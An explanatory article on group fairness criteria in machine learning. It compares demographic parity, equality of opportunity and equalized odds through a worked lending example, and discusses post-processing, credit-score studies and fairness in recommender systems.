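# Equality of opportunity, preference-based fairness and fairness objectives for collaborative filtering

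## Classifiers, recommenders and the case against demographic parity

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science and philosophy that studies whether programs that learn from data treat groups of people fairly. Much of the early work relied on demographic parity, a simple test that requires every group to get the favorable decision at the same rate. Three papers from 2016 and 2017 moved away from that test. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) and *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) deal with programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) deals with programs that make recommendations to people.

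A classifier is a program that makes yes-or-no decisions. To build one, a bank collects the files of earlier borrowers, including whether each repaid, and runs a learning algorithm that finds patterns separating those who repaid from those who defaulted. The result is usually a score for each new applicant, and the bank approves everyone above a threshold it picks. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, explain the idea with a bank that decides on loans by credit score alone. The American FICO score runs from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly use 620 as the cutoff for loans at prime rates. De Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, puts the default rate at that score at 18%. A higher threshold keeps out more defaulters, but also more people who would have repaid.

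Three symbols recur in this literature. Y is the true outcome the classifier tries to predict, with Y = 1 for the favorable case (here, repaying). Ŷ is the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for approval. A is the protected attribute, such as sex or race, that defines the groups across which the system's behavior is compared. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1.

Recommenders commonly use collaborative filtering, which predicts how much a user will like an item from the ratings or behavior of other users. If someone likes one film, and many people who like that film also like a second, the program predicts a high rating for the second. Almost every loan applicant wants the loan, but people want different films and courses, just as de Raaij points out that they want different online advertisements. A recommender therefore serves a user badly by pushing unwanted items as well as by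 hiding wanted ones.

### A lender and two groups

Suppose a lender sees 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group 0, 60 would repay; the lender approves 48 of them, along with 8 of the 40 who would default. In group 1, 30 would repay; the lender approves 15 of them, along with 7 of the 70 who would default. (No real lender knows how the people it refused would have behaved. The example grants that knowledge so that every rate has an exact value.)

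| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 48 | 15 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 12 | 15 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 8 | 7 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 32 | 63 |
| Base rate | 60% | 30% |
| Approval rate | 56% | 22% |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 0.8 | 15/30 = 0.5 |
| False positive rate | 8/40 = 0.2 | 7/70 = 0.1 |
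| Precision | 48/56 = 0.86 | 15/22 = 0.68 |

The first four rows make up a confusion matrix, and the rates below them differ only in the people they count. The true positive rate is the share of people who get the loan among those who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share who get it among those who would default. Precision is the share of people who repay among those the lender approved.

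The lender approves applicants in group 1 at less than half the rate in group 0, and it approves 50% of good borrowers in group 1, against 80% in group 0. But the lender could answer that it already takes more risk on group 1, since 32% of the loans it grants there go bad, against 14% in group 0. It could add that its decisions are right about equally often in both groups, for 80 applicants out of 100 in one and 78 in the other. All of these statements are true of the same 200 decisions, so arithmetic alone won't settle whether the lender is unfair to group 1.

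### Why ignoring the protected attribute does not help

Hardt and colleagues argue that deleting the protected attribute from the data is an ineffective way to make a classifier fair, because other features contain the same information. They call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and the other features "redundant encodings." The standard lending example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, is the ZIP code. An algorithm with no access to race learns that a borrower's ZIP code predicts repayment. Because housing segregation has tied ZIP codes to race, the lender may reject mostly the same Black applicants it would have rejected by using race directly.

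Data can encode a person's group without anyone knowing that it does. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe an informal study of Facebook friendships which found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends were enough to predict his own. Deleting that field from his profile would do almost nothing to hide it. They argue that a program with months or years of browsing history may well recover a person's group from traces spread over the whole record.

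Blindness to group membership can also cause mistakes. Dwork and colleagues imagine two cultures, one of which steers its most talented students into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the other does the reverse. An organization that knows only the second culture and ignores group membership will look for talent among finance students everywhere, and so pick the wrong people from the first.

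Recommenders often have no sensitive features to delete. Yao and Huang note that collaborative filtering infers hidden traits of users from their behavior, without using measured features such as age or sex, so a group difference in behavior still affects the predictions.

### Demographic parity and two objections

If hiding the attribute from the classifier fails, one can put a condition on the decisions instead. Demographic parity, which many authors call statistical parity, requires

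Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1),

that is, the same approval rate in both groups. The true outcome Y does not appear in the formula. The lender in the example fails the test at 56% against 22%. It would also fail the looser four-fifths rule of American employment law, which Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, set out alongside parity: a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and 22/56 is only 39%.

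Parity does deal with redundant encodings. Once approval rates match across groups, knowing that someone got a loan gives no information about their group, whatever features went into the score. Hardt and colleagues still consider parity seriously flawed for two reasons, which they credit to Dwork and colleagues (Moritz Hardt co-wrote both papers).

The first is that parity fixes how many people the lender approves in each group but not which people. To bring group 1 up to 56%, the lender could approve 56 of that group's 100 applicants at random. On average, about 17 of them would repay and 39 would default. The lender could keep choosing carefully in group 0 and still satisfy parity. De Raaij gives a more extreme case, in which a classifier gets everyone right in one group and everyone wrong in the other. It still satisfies parity because half of each group is qualified.

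Hardt and colleagues observe that this kind of carelessness can arise without ill will, when the lender has little or no training data from one group and its score there is close to a guess. Dwork and colleagues also consider malice. A company might deliberately choose unqualified members of a group so that their failures would justify refusing the group later. They also mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. Equal rates for whole groups also allow unfair selection within them. An advertiser can show an ad to two groups at equal rates while choosing people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are unlikely to want it in the other.

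This shows that parity isn't enough for fairness, but not that it does any harm. A lender that cares about its profits has its own reason to choose borrowers well wherever it has the data.

The second objection is more serious, because parity rules out a predictor that seems plainly acceptable. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those applicants who would repay. If that meant approving 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1, the lender would violate parity. Hardt and colleagues think such a predictor can hardly count as discriminatory, since its predictions match what actually happens.

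The example also shows that demographic parity forces even a perfect lender to make errors. If the lender approves r percent of each group, with r between 30 and 60, it must refuse 60 − r good borrowers in group 0 and approve r − 30 defaulters in group 1, which makes 30 wrong decisions out of 200 whatever r is. A rate outside that range produces more errors. With groups of equal size, the minimum number of errors for every 200 people, half from each group, is the gap between the base rates in percentage points, and no improvement in the score can reduce it. The four-fifths rule requires fewer errors, since the perfect lender could meet it by approving 60 people in group 0 and 48 in group 1, with 18 wrong decisions. Foulds and Pan, defending parity, similarly argue that a softer penalty on the gap can often increase equality considerably with little loss of accuracy.

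### When tastes differ

Yao and Huang raise a related objection to parity in recommenders. Earlier work had enforced it by penalizing any difference between the average ratings predicted for two groups of users. Yao and Huang argue that this makes sense only if preferences are unrelated to group membership. If women and men like different things, a program that must predict the same average rating for both will get some users' ratings wrong.

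In the movie ratings that Yao and Huang used, men's and women's average scores differed only slightly. On a scale from 1 to 5, women gave musicals an average of 3.79 and men 3.58. For romance the averages were 3.64 and 3.55, and for action films both were 3.45. The number of films they rated differed much more. The average man rated 83 action films and the average woman 52, while women rated an average of 55 romances and men 37. Since people mostly rate what they have chosen to watch, the average scores probably understate the difference in taste. But Yao and Huang warn that people who are never recommended some kind of item will rarely rate it, so the counts can reflect what a group's members were steered toward as well as what they like.

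### Parity as the goal itself

The defense of parity starts from the same doubt about the record. The argument from the perfect predictor rests on the assumption that Y is a fact about the world that a fair system should respect. Foulds and Pan reply that people who impose strict parity usually believe that unfair processes produced the data, in which case a perfectly accurate classifier would perpetuate the unfairness. They cite a program that St George's, a medical school in London, developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s to screen applicants. Its developers adjusted it until its scores had a correlation of more than 90% with the selection panel's. This made it an excellent classifier as measured by agreement with the recorded outcome, but by imitating the panel it reduced the chances of women and racial minorities.

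Repayment is a more objective label than a panel's opinion, but it can mislead in two ways that call for different responses. The first is bad measurement. Suppose 60 people in group 1 would repay, but the records show only 30 because debt collectors gave late payers in group 0 more time before writing them off. A perfect predictor of the records would refuse 30 good borrowers, and equal approval rates would come closer to the truth. Demographic parity is easiest to justify in this case, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it when flawed or biased measurement makes the label unreliable.

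The record may also be accurate but reflect an unjust world. Group 1 may really repay less often because discrimination has left it with lower incomes. Foulds and Pan cite a 1965 speech in which President Lyndon Johnson described a race between two runners, one of them in shackles. If the shackles come off halfway through, that runner is still forty yards behind, and it seems fair to let him make up the distance. Foulds and Pan also separate the prediction from the decision. A bank can predict repayment as accurately as possible and still choose to allocate loans by another rule for the sake of equality.

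Whether it should is less clear. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish the potential people are born with, the abilities they go on to develop, and the measurements a decision-maker sees. Unequal schools and family connections create gaps between potential and abilities, and faulty tests create gaps between abilities and measurements. Hertweck and colleagues give two counterexamples to the rule that parity is right exactly when unjust disparities or measurement errors have caused the gap, and conclude that the injustice of a difference does not by itself settle whether to impose parity. The effects of the remedy also matter. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) discusses the worry that parity may hurt the group that is already worse off. For example, if the records are accurate, a lender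 that approves 56 people in group 1 must lend to at least 26 who will default, and a default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal would have. A place on a shortlist for a job interview carries much less of that risk, so the case for parity is stronger there.

The critics of parity thought it could be appropriate in some cases. Dwork and colleagues saw a danger in doing without it. If nearly all of a small group has low credit scores, a hostile company can replace its low-credit offer with an insulting one and drive away most of the group while losing few other customers. They designed a procedure that imposes parity and otherwise treats similar people as similarly as possible, and called it fair affirmative action. Hardt, in a blog post that Foulds and Pan quote, wrote that parity is not unreasonable for some applications, though he called any paper that adopts it as a general measure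 of fairness "fundamentally flawed". Zafar and colleagues also concede that parity may be the eventual goal in certain cases.

Three papers propose other criteria for the remaining cases. Hardt and colleagues equalize approval rates across groups only among people with the same true outcome. Their equality of opportunity criterion does this for people who would repay. Zafar and colleagues ask that each group prefer the decisions it gets to specified alternatives, rather than that groups be treated equally. They call their two versions of this preferred treatment and preferred impact. Yao and Huang equalize the errors that a recommender makes about different groups of users.

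## Equality of opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues propose two criteria. The stricter one, equalized odds, requires the decision and the protected attribute to be independent conditional on the true outcome:

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y

Under equalized odds, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help predict whether they will get a loan if you already know whether they would repay. The lender in the running example fails this test. It approves 63 of the 90 applicants who would repay (70%), but the rate is 80% in group 0 and 50% in group 1.

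If Y, Ŷ and A each take only two values, the condition amounts to two equations, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)

Equality of opportunity is weaker than equalized odds because it requires only that the true positive rates match. In lending, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but the chance may differ between groups for applicants who would default.

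The lender's true positive rates are 30 points apart and its false positive rates 10 points apart. It could reach equality of opportunity by approving 24 of the 30 good borrowers in group 1 instead of 15. Equalized odds would also require matching the false positive rates, for example by approving 14 of the 70 defaulters in group 1 instead of 7. The lender would then approve 38% of group 1 and 56% of group 0, which still violates demographic parity. Both criteria allow approval rates to differ when the groups differ in the share of people who would repay.

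The conditional form also applies to outcomes with more than two values and to scores. If a credit score is independent of group among people with the same true outcome, any single cutoff on that score satisfies equalized odds.

In lending, "positive" means the favorable decision, but in criminal justice it usually means a prediction that someone will reoffend. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a finding by the news organization ProPublica that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, had a false positive rate twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. A false positive here is a person who would not reoffend but whom the program labels high-risk. This corresponds to a good borrower whom the lender refuses, so ProPublica had found a violation of equality of opportunity.

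### Perfect and useless classifiers

A lender with perfect foresight has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group, so it satisfies both criteria even when unequal base rates make it fail demographic parity. A nearly perfect lender comes close to satisfying them. If it refuses at most 5% of the borrowers in each group who would repay, its true positive rates can't differ by more than 5 points. Hardt and colleagues therefore see their criteria as aligned with the goal of building accurate classifiers.

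But a lender that refuses everyone also satisfies both criteria, since its true and false positive rates are zero in both groups. So does a lender that approves everyone or decides by coin flip. Hardt and colleagues therefore use the criteria as constraints, and the lender should look for the classifier with the least costly errors among those that satisfy one of them.

The lender could still close the 30-point gap by refusing 18 more good borrowers in group 0, which would help nobody in group 1. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) raise it in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* against the standard fairness metrics, which all require equality between groups even if everyone ends up worse off.

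### The argument for the criteria

Hardt and colleagues do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it depends on three premises:

1. The data measure the true outcome reliably.
2. People with Y = 1 are the ones with a claim to the favorable decision.
3. The decision maker should bear the cost of uncertainty, and not the group that is hard to predict.

Hardt and colleagues argue that all supervised learning (training a program on examples with known outcomes) needs reliably measured outcomes, and that its wide success suggests they are often available. They also warn that the measurement may itself be biased and that someone who knows the field has to check it. One objection is that records often reflect prejudice or mistakes, as in the St George's case.

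The premise about claims is natural in lending. Refusing someone who would have repaid is a mistake by the lender's own standards because the lender loses the interest, and it also denies the applicant a loan. Baumann and colleagues call a feature that gives people different claims to a benefit a "claim differentiator", and in equality of opportunity that feature is Y. They note that using Y this way for loans assumes that only people who repay have a legitimate claim, that the consequences for defaulters do not matter, and that a loan is worth the same to everyone. They think there are good reasons to dispute each assumption.

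The premise is weaker when Y is itself somebody's decision, as in two of Hardt and colleagues' other examples, college admission and promotion. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) separates the recorded decision from the "desert decision", the one a person would have received without any unfairness, which nobody can observe directly. If a company has passed over deserving women, they appear in its data with Y = 0, so equality of opportunity does not protect them.

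The premise about uncertainty is the most distinctive part of the argument. A lender may have plenty of data on group 0 and little on group 1. If it cares only about profit, it will refuse most of group 1, including good borrowers, because it can't tell which applicants would repay. If group 1 is small, the lender loses little profit, so it has little reason to improve.

Equality of opportunity shifts the cost of a poor score to the lender. The lender has to approve 24 of the 30 good borrowers in group 1, and with a poor score it might have to approve 40 defaulters to reach them. Better data that cut those 40 to 14 would save it 26 bad loans. Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender, unlike the applicants, can decide to invest in such data. Equalized odds creates a stronger incentive to do so, because the lender can no longer accept a high false positive rate in group 1 alone. It has to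 use error rates it can achieve in every group, so a poor score for a small group costs it money on all its customers.

The objection is that better data may not exist. Barocas and colleagues imagine that most defaults follow unexpected layoffs, that one group holds less secure jobs, and that nobody can predict layoffs when the loan is made. In that case, more data would not equalize the error rates. They also observe that a decision maker may pass the cost on to the people it serves, as a lender could by raising interest rates.

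### When to require equalized odds

The choice between the two criteria depends on whether errors about people with Y = 0 are also a fairness concern. Barocas and colleagues argue that in most domains unjust refusals matter much more than undue leniency. In bail decisions, for instance, the main worry is that judges will detain people in one group who would not have reoffended. Releasing people who do reoffend endangers the public, but the danger depends on their total number, not on how many belong to each group. On this view, equality of opportunity addresses most of the fairness concern.

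However, some favorable decisions harm the people who get them by mistake. The lender with the poor score approves 40 of the 70 defaulters in group 1, or 57%, compared with 20% in group 0. If a default leaves a borrower worse off than a refusal, this lender satisfies equality of opportunity, but the harm falls more heavily on the group that the criterion was meant to help. Equalized odds would rule out this difference in approval rates.

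Medicine provides a clearer case. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, describe an invasive examination that helps people who have a disease and harms people who don't. They conclude that Black and white patients with the disease should have the same chance of getting the examination, and those without it the same chance of avoiding it. (They present this as an example of demographic parity, but the condition they end with is equalized odds.)

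Equalized odds, the stronger criterion, is also worse for the decision maker. In Hardt and colleagues' study of American credit scores, the scores were most accurate for white people. Under equality of opportunity, a lender can use that accuracy to reject a larger share of white defaulters than of defaulters from other groups. Equalized odds forbids this because it requires defaulters from every group to have the same chance of getting a loan.

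### Oblivious criteria

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the decision (or score), the true outcome and the protected attribute. Equality of opportunity and equalized odds are oblivious, so the eight counts in the previous section's table are enough to determine whether the lender satisfies them. Demographic parity and predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups, are also oblivious. The rule that similar people should receive similar treatment is not oblivious, because applying it requires a judgment about which features make two applicants similar.

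An auditor can therefore test a classifier without seeing how it works, which helps with credit scores because their formulas are usually secret. Hardt and colleagues also wanted to avoid subjective interpretations of individual features. But two lenders can have identical tables for very different reasons, and no oblivious test can distinguish between them. Hardt and colleagues therefore say that their test cannot prove a classifier fair or unfair, and they recommend using it to find problems that deserve a closer look.

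The joint distribution also covers only the people who applied. Barocas and colleagues point out that an institution can discourage a group from applying without violating the standard statistical criteria. Suppose the lender satisfies equalized odds by approving 24 of 30 good borrowers and 14 of 70 defaulters in group 1, and then discourages half of the people in each category from applying. It now approves 12 of 15 good borrowers and 7 of 35 defaulters. The approval rates are still 80% and 20%, so the lender still satisfies equalized odds.

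### The philosophical idea of equality of opportunity

Hardt and colleagues took the name of their criterion from a much older philosophical debate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the difference in true positive rates as a translation of the equal opportunity that egalitarian philosophers such as John Rawls defended. But the philosophical term covers several ideals, some far more demanding than others.

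*Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) distinguishes fair contests from fair life chances. Formal equality of opportunity (also called careers open to talents) requires only a fair contest: anyone may compete, and the judges consider only relevant qualifications. The philosopher Bernard Williams showed its limits by imagining a society that prizes its warriors and opens the warrior class to everyone. Warriors' children keep winning the places because only they have had the food and training needed to qualify. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that people have a fair chance to become qualified.

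Arif Khan and colleagues place equalized odds and equality of opportunity in between, under what the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls "formal-plus" equality of opportunity. Fishkin worries that the test may be wrong about some groups. If the SAT, an American college admission test, underestimates students who couldn't afford preparation, a fair contest would give them points to compensate. The test's errors should not depend on group membership.

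The fit is good but not exact, because true positive rates can differ even when a score underestimates nobody. For example, with the same base rates of 60% and 30%, group 0 might have 50 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 50 with a 30% chance, while group 1 has 20 people with a 90% chance and 80 with a 15% chance. A lender that approves everyone with a 90% chance reaches 45 of the 60 people in group 0 who would repay (75%) and 18 of the 30 in group 1 (60%). If it closes this gap by lending more in group 1, it will approve people with a 15% chance of repaying while refusing people in group 0 with a 30% chance. These extra loans don't make predictions more accurate, which was the purpose of Fishkin's extra points.

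Heidari and colleagues make a bolder connection, to Rawls's principle that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their social background. Economists express this with a person's circumstances c, which should not matter, and effort e, which stands for everything the person can fairly be held accountable for. If F(u | c, e) is the distribution of benefits u among people with the same c and e, the principle requires

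F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

for every level of effort and any two circumstances c and c′. Heidari and colleagues let c be the group and e the true outcome Y, and they define the benefit as u = Ŷ − Y. A good borrower then gets 0 if approved and −1 if refused, while a defaulter gets 1 if approved and 0 if refused. These benefits have the same distribution in both groups exactly when the approval rates match at each value of Y, which is equalized odds. The proof does not support equality of opportunity in Hardt and colleagues' sense, which ignores everyone with Y = 0.

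The same formula yields demographic parity if we treat everyone as having made the same effort. Under equalized odds, then, people are fully accountable for whether they repay, while under demographic parity they aren't accountable for it at all. Heidari and colleagues warn that the assumption behind equalized odds can be wrong, since past injustice may have affected who is able to repay.

The economist John Roemer proposed a position between these two that measures a person's effort by their rank among people in the same circumstances. In Heidari and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian formula compares Alice with Bob, while Roemer's compares her with Ben because each has the most education in their own group. A lender that followed Roemer and approved the same top percentage of each group would satisfy demographic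 parity.

Arif Khan and colleagues accept this account of Roemer but reject the link between equalized odds and Rawls. They argue that Rawls's principle governs a society's institutions over whole lifetimes and cannot be reduced to a test of one decision. The algebra is not in dispute, and they have the better case on the interpretation, because Rawls wanted to remove the influence of people's starting place, and Y already reflects that influence. Hardt is also cautious in his later textbook, where he and his co-authors write that equal error rates are the hardest of the main statistical criteria to connect rigorously to a moral idea. They find the closest match in a "middle view" of equality of opportunity, which makes individual decision makers bear some of the burden of correcting past disadvantage.

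The statistic leaves out what Arif Khan and colleagues call the "before" and "after" problems. People use their advantages to become qualified before a contest, and the winners gain further advantages for the next one. Suppose group 1 repays less often only because its members grew up poorer. A lender with perfect foresight approves 60 people in group 0 and 30 in group 1. The borrowers buy houses and start businesses, and their children have more wealth when they apply for loans. The gap in base rates may widen with each generation, even though the lender satisfies equalized odds every time.

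## Adjusting a classifier to meet the criteria, and the cost

Hardt and colleagues adjust an unfair classifier's decisions without retraining it, a method called post-processing. The lender can train any model it likes, then make each final decision using only the applicant's group and the model's original decision or score. To design the adjustment, the lender needs only aggregate data on how decisions, groups and outcomes are jointly distributed, and does not need to look inside the model. But it must know each applicant's group when it decides, and discrimination law may forbid rules that use group membership.

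### The error rates within reach

Take the simplest case, in which the lender has only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions. For each group it picks two probabilities. An applicant whom the classifier approved keeps the loan with probability p, and an applicant whom it refused gets a loan anyway with probability q. If TPR and FPR are the group's original true and false positive rates, the new ones are

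new TPR = p × TPR + q × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = p × FPR + q × (1 − FPR)

Setting p = 1 and q = 0 leaves every decision unchanged. Setting both to 0 refuses everyone, setting both to 1 approves everyone, and setting p = 0 and q = 1 reverses every decision. On a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate, these four choices are the corners of a quadrilateral. The pairs of rates that can be achieved by varying p and q are exactly the points in this quadrilateral. In the running example, the corners for group 0, with the false positive rate first, are (0, 0), (0.2, 0.8), (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.2). For group 1 they are (0, 0), (0.1, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5).

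Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where the two figures overlap. Equality of opportunity only requires them to be at the same height. The lender wants the point with the lowest expected cost among those the criterion allows. Finding it involves four unknowns, a p and a q for each group. The cost and the constraints are linear in these unknowns, so this is a linear program, which software can solve quickly.

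### The lender's best options

Suppose a wrong refusal costs the lender as much as a bad loan, so it wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible. It starts with 42 wrong decisions among its 200 applicants.

Cutting group 0's true positive rate from 0.8 to 0.5 and leaving group 1 as it is achieves equality of opportunity with the fewest wrong decisions. To do this, the lender withdraws a random three eighths of its approvals in group 0, or 21 of 56 loans. Of those 21 loans, 18 would have gone to people who would repay. The number of wrong decisions rises to 57.

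Raising group 1 to 0.8 instead would be worse, because the classifier can't distinguish the 15 good borrowers from the 63 defaulters it refused in that group. To reach nine more of the good ones, the lender would have to approve 60% of all 78 at random, including about 38 defaulters, and would end up with about 71 wrong decisions. Raising group 1 would be cheaper if refusing a good borrower cost more than about one and a half times as much as a default, but in lending a default usually costs more than a missed loan.

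For equalized odds, the best common point is a false positive rate of 4/31 and a true positive rate of 16/31. The lender randomly refuses 11/31 of group 0's approved applicants and approves 1/31 of group 1's refused applicants. Group 1 gains about two and a half loans on average, about two of which go to people who will default.

| | Original | Equality of opportunity | Equalized odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
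| Group 0, true positive rate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Group 0, false positive rate | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| Group 1, true positive rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Group 1, false positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Expected wrong decisions out of 200 | 42 | 57 | 57.7 |

### Using a score

These fixes are crude because a yes-or-no decision carries so little information. A score carries more, so it allows less harmful fixes. Suppose the lender also has a score for each applicant, and 20 applicants in group 1 fall just below the cutoff, 9 of whom would repay. If the lender lowers group 1's cutoff to accept all 20, that group's true positive rate rises to 24/30, the same as group 0's. The lender then makes 44 wrong decisions instead of 57, and nobody in group 0 loses a loan.

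Each threshold on a score gives a false positive rate and a true positive rate. Moving the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom traces the ROC curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and each group has its own curve. For equality of opportunity, the lender needs a point with the same true positive rate, or height, on each curve. If the curves have no jumps, such points always exist, so one fixed threshold per group is enough and nobody's loan depends on chance. The cost is a convex function of the shared true positive rate, so Hardt and colleagues can find its minimum with a simple search that keeps narrowing the range.

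Equalized odds is harder, because the lender needs the same point on every group's curve. The curves may meet only at the two ends, where the lender refuses or approves everyone, or they may cross where it would approve far too many defaulters. The lender can solve this by using two thresholds for a group. It approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between at random with a fixed probability. Mixing thresholds can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal, including points on straight lines across dents in the curve. The best points common to all groups then lie along whichever group's boundary is lowest, so the lender can do no better for any group than it can for the one with the least informative score.

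### How close the result comes to the best fair classifier

One might expect a classifier built to be fair from the start to beat one that the lender patches afterwards. Hardt and colleagues prove that it can't if the original score is good enough. The score they have in mind is the Bayes-optimal one,

R* = E[Y | X, A],

which is the probability that a person will repay given their group A and everything else in their file, X. Whatever the costs of the two errors, the lender can derive the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds from R* and the group alone. The same is true of equality of opportunity and of any other oblivious criterion, including demographic parity.

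The proof takes any fair classifier that uses the whole file and builds a new one from it. The new classifier replaces each applicant's file with that of a randomly chosen person in the same group with the same R*, then applies the original classifier to the substitute. It therefore uses only the applicant's score and group. Because R* contains everything the file reveals about repayment, the swap leaves each group's error rates unchanged, so the cost and fairness also stay the same.

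Nobody has a perfect score, so they also bound the loss from starting with an imperfect one, R̂:

E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)] ≤ E[ℓ(Y*, Y)] + 2√2 · d(R̂, R*)

Here ℓ is the loss from a decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, Ŷ is the fair classifier derived from R̂, and Y* is the best possible fair classifier. The distance d is the largest difference between the shares of people who score above a threshold under R̂ and under R*, at any threshold, in either group and for either true outcome. If d is at most one percentage point, the derived classifier makes at most about three more errors per 100 applicants than the best fair one.

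The guarantee only compares one fair classifier with another, so the result may still be inaccurate, or much less accurate than the original. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when the decision maker can no longer improve its features or collect more data.

### The credit score study

To see what the criteria might cost a lender, Hardt and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The imagined lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a default loses about four and a half times what a repaid loan earns. Hardt and colleagues then computed the lender's most profitable score thresholds under different rules.

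| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
| --- | --- |
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone (race-blind) | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule costs the lender almost nothing, but it still leaves Black people who would not default much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reverses this difference and costs the lender 30% of its profit, more than four times the cost of equality of opportunity. Equalized odds, which stops the lender from exploiting its more accurate scores for white applicants, costs nearly three times as much as equality of opportunity. It also makes the lender more cautious, so people in every group who would not default find it slightly harder to get a loan.

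The ranking is more informative than the percentages. An 18% chance of falling behind on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan, so a real lender with these customers would face different stakes. The study used the broader measure because a higher default rate makes the difference between the two criteria easier to see.

### Post-processing against fairness in training

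*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar, Srebro and colleagues, 2017) showed how badly post-processing can fail when the original classifier is not based on a good score. Suppose half of all loan applicants would repay. Group membership alone predicts this correctly for 95% of applicants, and one item in the file, say a steady job, predicts it correctly for 90%. A classifier trained to make as few errors as possible uses only group membership, so it approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

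Post-processing can't fix this classifier. It uses only the decision and the group, which now carry the same information, so it can't distinguish good borrowers from bad ones within a group. To satisfy equalized odds, it must treat everyone alike, which makes half of its decisions wrong. A lender that based its decisions on the job alone would also satisfy equalized odds, but with an error rate of only 10%.

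This is consistent with the theorem about the Bayes-optimal score. Within each group, that score would be higher for people with steady jobs, so group thresholds could use the difference, which a yes-or-no decision discards. But Woodworth and colleagues give a second example in which the lender trains a score, with a limit on how many features the model can use or how much weight it can give them. The best score under that limit still depends on group alone, and post-processing fails again. Since anyone learning from a finite dataset has to restrict the model somehow, they conclude that fairness must be imposed during training. They propose training on part of the data under an approximate fairness constraint, then post-processing on the rest to shrink the remaining gap.

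Many later papers reported methods that beat post-processing, but Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that these comparisons often contained two mistakes. They required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly while allowing the rival methods to leave some gap. They also started from different underlying models, so a rival could do better just because its model predicted more accurately.

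To correct the second mistake, Cruz and Hardt reverse post-processing by taking a model trained to be fair and resetting its group thresholds for accuracy alone. This "unprocessing" shows how good the underlying score is. They trained 1,000 models for each of 11 tasks, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 settings each. The data came mostly from a large US census survey. For each task, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of fairness, and adjusted its thresholds to allow different gaps in error rates between groups. For every gap, the result matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error.

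On three of the five main census tasks, a fairness method produced the most accurate underlying model. But its advantage was a better score, which the lender could then post-process like any other. Hardt had an interest in defending a method he co-invented, but the design is hard to fault on that account, since the rival methods were tuned extensively. The study covers only data in tables, where common algorithms probably come close to the Bayes-optimal score. Failures like those Woodworth and colleagues describe may be more common with images or text.

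More recent results mostly agree. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, trained classifiers on synthetic data, which imitates a real dataset but reveals little about any one person in it. They scored each method by how far it was from perfect accuracy with no gap between groups. Post-processing did better than changing the training data in 72.8% of paired comparisons and better than changing the training algorithm in 79.2%. They measured gaps in true positive rates and approval rates between two groups at a time, but did not measure full equalized odds.

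By contrast, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a training method that reached 83.3% accuracy on a standard income dataset, compared with 80.3% for post-processing, with nearly the same equalized-odds gap. The method's scores also ranked people better, so some of the advantage may come from the underlying model, which unprocessing would help to check.

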